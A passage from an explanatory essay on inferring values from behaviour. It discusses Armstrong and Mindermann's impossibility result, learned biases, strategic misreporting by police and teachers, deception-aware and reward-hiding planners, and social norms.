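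The same argument applies to physics, but the ambiguity matters less there. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that happened, and by this measure that law would be about as simple as the usual ones. But both descriptions make the same predictions, which are mostly what a physicist needs. A value learner acts on the reward function alone, so two explanations that predict identical behaviour can lead it to do opposite things. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, however the learner acts, some reward function fits the evidence and makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

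Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour to David Hume's point that a description of what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption. The learner needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many of these assumptions, though not all. In research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

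### Small assumptions and learned biases

Even a weak assumption about how a demonstrator acts can greatly narrow down what they value. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards in his hand could beat hers. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. These two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who assumes that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows could tell which one she has by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards.

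Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data. They simulated demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares had positive or negative values. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse moves at random, for 12 types in all. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the demonstrators' movements from rewards, then used it in reverse to infer rewards from movements.

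One version of the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations and used them to learn the demonstrators' biases. Another was given none of the rewards, but started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the demonstrators. The scores below are averages, calculated from the study's results, of the share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

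| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming random slips | 75% | 85% |
| Network, biases learned using known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, biases learned from a near-perfect start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the biases avoided the worst failures of a wrong assumption. But for demonstrators without noise, an exact calculation that ignored their biases did better than any network, because the network's own errors lowered the score more than ignoring the biases did. When the researchers removed the near-perfect start and gave the system no known rewards, its score fell to about 3%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest such a poor result for a learner that assumes almost nothing.

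None of these demonstrators was trying to influence a record. When people are, assuming that they plan almost perfectly could make the learner's inferences less accurate. An officer who downgrades assaults to avoid punishment is planning well, so the learner would conclude that the job's goal is to keep counts low. Learning from tasks where the demonstrator's rewards are known is more promising. If officers label old files with nothing at stake, the learner can reasonably assume that they are trying to be accurate, and use those labels to learn how they judge cases.

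A departure from ideal rationality can be informative if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an example in which a rational person near a hole moves away from it regardless of what they want, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Only the optimist's choice reveals which reward is larger. Similarly, an officer who records a felony despite expecting a reprimand gives stronger evidence of a sincere opinion than one who risks nothing.

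### Two police districts

Suppose officers in one district record 30 of 100 borderline assaults as felonies. They may think that 30% of such assaults are felonies and report honestly. Or they may think that 70% are felonies but record only 30% because their superiors punish high counts. Under both explanations, each report has a 30% chance of a felony label, so the probability of the recorded labels is $0.3^{30} \times 0.7^{70}$. A learner that starts by giving the two explanations equal probability will still do so after a million such reports.

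Now add a district where high counts carry no penalty, and where officers record 60 of 100 borderline assaults as felonies. The sincere account predicted 30% there and the pressure account 70%. The evidence favours the pressure account by

$$\frac{0.7^{60} \times 0.3^{40}}{0.3^{60} \times 0.7^{40}} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{20} \approx 23 \text{ million to one}$$

Even a learner that had given the pressure account only one chance in a thousand would now be almost certain of it.

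That confidence depends on the districts being alike. Shah and colleagues need a similar assumption, that a demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they call it a strong one. Perhaps more of the borderline assaults in the second district involve weapons, and officers in both districts sincerely apply the same standard. Consider a third account, on which all the officers are sincere but the districts differ in some unknown way, so that every felony rate from 0% to 100% in the second district was equally likely beforehand. The probability of the second district's labels is then

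$$\int_0^1 q^{60}(1-q)^{40}\,dq = \frac{1}{101\binom{100}{60}}$$

This is about 1.2 times their probability under the pressure account. The seemingly overwhelming evidence therefore does nothing to rule out the possibility that the officers reported sincerely and their districts had different cases. More reports from the same two districts would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not explain it.

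The districts could differ in other ways. Officers in the second might hold a stricter view of assault, or might gain extra staff by reporting more crime, in which case their 60% would be too high. Officers in the first who have trained for years under the penalty may also come to believe that most of these assaults really are minor. If that district then dropped the penalty and its count stayed at 30%, the learner would correctly infer that its officers were now sincere, but it would miss that the old penalty had shaped their opinion.

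A better test would give officers from both districts the same 100 written accounts, without names or places, and promise that their answers will have no consequences. If both groups label about 60 as felonies, pressure is the likely cause of the first district's low count. If officers from the first district still label only 30 as felonies, they apply a different standard. This test still assumes that the officers are reasonable people trying to answer correctly, because an officer who tried to mislabel the accounts and consistently failed would give the same answers.

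### Learners that expect deception

Some research starts from an opponent who is actively hiding something. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the assistance game into a contest over a computer network. An attacker knows what it is after, perhaps payment details or perhaps disruption, and the defender does not. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability that the attacker has aim $\theta$, then an action $a$ changes it to

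$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a \mid \theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(a \mid \theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

where $\pi(a \mid \theta)$ is how often an attacker with that aim would take that action.

Suppose the defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to be a thief or a saboteur. If thieves probe the payment server 90% of the time and saboteurs 30%, a probe raises the probability that the attacker is a thief to 75%. If saboteurs bluff by also probing it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 50%, just as the learner could infer nothing about the officers from the 30% felony rate. The defender doesn't know how often saboteurs bluff, so it cannot do this calculation. Zhang and colleagues show that it can instead work out its best defence from a related game that requires only the attacker's visible actions.

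In simulations on random networks of six to ten nodes, attackers gained less against this defence than against one that learned their aims from earlier behaviour and then treated them as settled. Zhang and colleagues think this is because an attacker cannot bluff forever and must eventually attack its real target.

Misreporting usually has no such final move. An officer who records a burglary as unlawful entry benefits from the false record itself, and can do the same next month without revealing another aim. Waiting will not expose the practice unless what really happened has consequences that the person reporting does not control, such as the deaths that Zapzalka and colleagues used to test diagnosis codes.

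Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, studied how demonstrators can hide what they value. Forest rangers, for instance, may want to patrol where the animals are without revealing those places to poachers. An older method makes the rangers' movements as random as possible while keeping the patrols useful enough. Chirra and colleagues proved that this still reveals which places are more valuable, because those places get more visits. If three places have values of 3, 2 and 1, the rangers might visit them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time, so an observer could rank them by counting visits. In simulations, ten demonstrations were enough for an observer to infer rewards that led to almost the best possible behaviour.

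Chirra and colleagues instead have the agent spend as much time as possible in misleading places while still meeting a minimum standard of useful work. This hid the rewards much better than randomness did, but only slightly better than a rival method that adds noise to the planner's calculations. Across three simulated environments, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.03 to 0.30 for the best version of their method and 0.09 to 0.31 for the rival. Another version of their method did worse than the rival in all three.

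The experiments also included observers who knew about the deception. These observers sorted the agent's behaviour into clusters and trusted either a random cluster or the one with the most activity. They did no better than an ordinary learner, but both strategies were fairly crude, and a more sophisticated one might succeed.

An observer who suspects deception can also misread an honest demonstrator. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, showed 69 people partial routes across a map, warned them that the traveller might be hiding its destination, and asked them to guess where it was going. The deceptive travellers' destinations were generally harder to guess, but early in the journey people also tended to favour a wrong destination for the honest traveller. Liu and colleagues suspect that the warning made participants expect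 a trick, though guesses at that stage were close to chance. A value learner that assumes police pressure everywhere could make the same mistake and wrongly adjust an honest felony rate from 30% up to 70%.

### Choosing what to observe

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026), the learner chooses the situations in which it observes people. In the paper's anti-poaching example, rangers commit to a patrol plan, and poachers respond by favouring the places that look best to them under that plan. The rangers want to learn what the poachers value so they can design better patrols.

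Bergerault and colleagues prove that rangers who only see how poachers respond to a single patrol plan can end up with a poor plan, even if they watch forever. Suppose rangers always patrol place A and never place B, and poachers visit both equally. A and B might each be worth 4 to the poachers, with patrols making no difference. Or B might be worth 4 and A worth 10, with patrols reducing A's value by 6. The rangers can't tell these possibilities apart until they leave A unguarded for a while. If the poachers then visit A more, the patrols had been deterring them.

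Their algorithm repeatedly estimates what the poachers value, then picks the patrol plan that should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. After an initial exploratory phase, the loss from acting on the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. They prove that no method can beat this rate in the hardest cases. They tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements, with 23 possible patrol schedules and 23 poaching sites. It roughly matched or beat all five alternatives, including some that learned from poachers' responses to patrols that were already optimal.

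A police department could do something similar by suspending the penalty for high counts in randomly chosen districts and weeks. Chance would then decide which officers faced the penalty, which would deal with the main weakness of the two-district comparison. However, Bergerault and colleagues assume that the poachers respond only to the current patrol plan and do not try to influence future ones. Poachers who realised that the rangers were experimenting could stay away from A until the test ended. Officers might likewise keep their counts low during the penalty-free weeks if they expected their superiors to use the results against them later.

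### What people do, expect and endorse

Even if the learner correctly infers that officers sincerely think 60% of borderline assaults are felonies, their judgement is not necessarily the norm. People may condemn a widespread practice, tolerate it, or think it is right.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates these possibilities in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She says a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should too, perhaps with punishment for those who don't. Bicchieri calls these empirical and normative expectations. They are separate from a person's own opinion of the rule, so a norm can survive even if most people privately dislike it.

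Consider three invented schools, each with 100 teachers, where the pass mark is 65 and most teachers raise a 64 to a 65.

| Number of teachers who | School that condemns it | School that tolerates it | School that expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a 64 to a 65 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Think that doing so is wrong | 85 | 60 | 10 |
| Would criticise a colleague who did it | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| Would criticise a colleague who refused | 0 | 5 | 60 |

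The exam scores could be identical in all three schools, so collecting more scores would not help us tell them apart. If teachers condemn the practice, a system that marks exams should leave the 64 unchanged. If they expect it, lifting a marginal pupil is a norm in its own right, and it conflicts with the norm of accurate marking. The tolerant school is the hardest case, because a teacher who overlooks a colleague's generosity may not want a computer to add a point to every 64 in the country.

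Criticism can be misleading too. The 60 teachers who would criticise a colleague for refusing may do so only because they think the others expect it. If most of them said in private interviews that they would rather stop, a learner that relied on public criticism would have preserved a practice that most of them didn't want. The learner should therefore ask teachers both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, since a large gap between the answers suggests that the teachers have misread one another.

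Like any other record, the answers need protection from strategic reporting. A teacher who fears discipline will condemn the practice whatever they believe, so the answers should be anonymous, and the questions could concern a pupil at another school. It also matters who is asked, because teachers may see raising a mark as harmless kindness, while a pupil who earned a 65 honestly, or an employer who relies on the diploma, may disagree.

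### Writing the norm down

If behaviour is such poor evidence, a developer could state the norm directly. The law already defines burglary, and a coding manual can say that a diabetes code requires a particular blood test result. A system that follows such a rule does not have to guess from thousands of distorted files what the officers or coders were trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result strengthens the case for stating norms, because a learner needs assumptions about values anyway. If its developers write those assumptions down, other people can object to them and check whether the system follows them.

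The people who write rules have interests too. An insurer would prefer a broad definition of a diagnosis that raises the payments it receives, and a police chief would prefer a narrow definition of a serious assault. Lobbying for a convenient definition can achieve the same result as misreporting, and no back-check would find it, because every record would match the rule. Written rules can also make gaming easier, as happened in Colombia once officials learned the poverty formula.

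Rules also leave gaps. A law that makes an assault a felony if the injury is "serious" still requires someone to decide whether a broken finger qualifies. Reporting incentives can most easily influence decisions in such borderline cases. The developer can get those decisions from people who read anonymous files and gain nothing from either answer.

When the rule and these judgements conflict, either could be wrong. John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is to revise principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, but Armstrong and Mindermann say it is still disputed and underdefined. A developer can at least find out who wrote the rule and who benefits from its wording. If nearly all the readers think a broken finger is serious, and the police department that wrote the definition excluding it is also held accountable for the number of felonies, the definition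 is more likely to be wrong than the readers' judgement.
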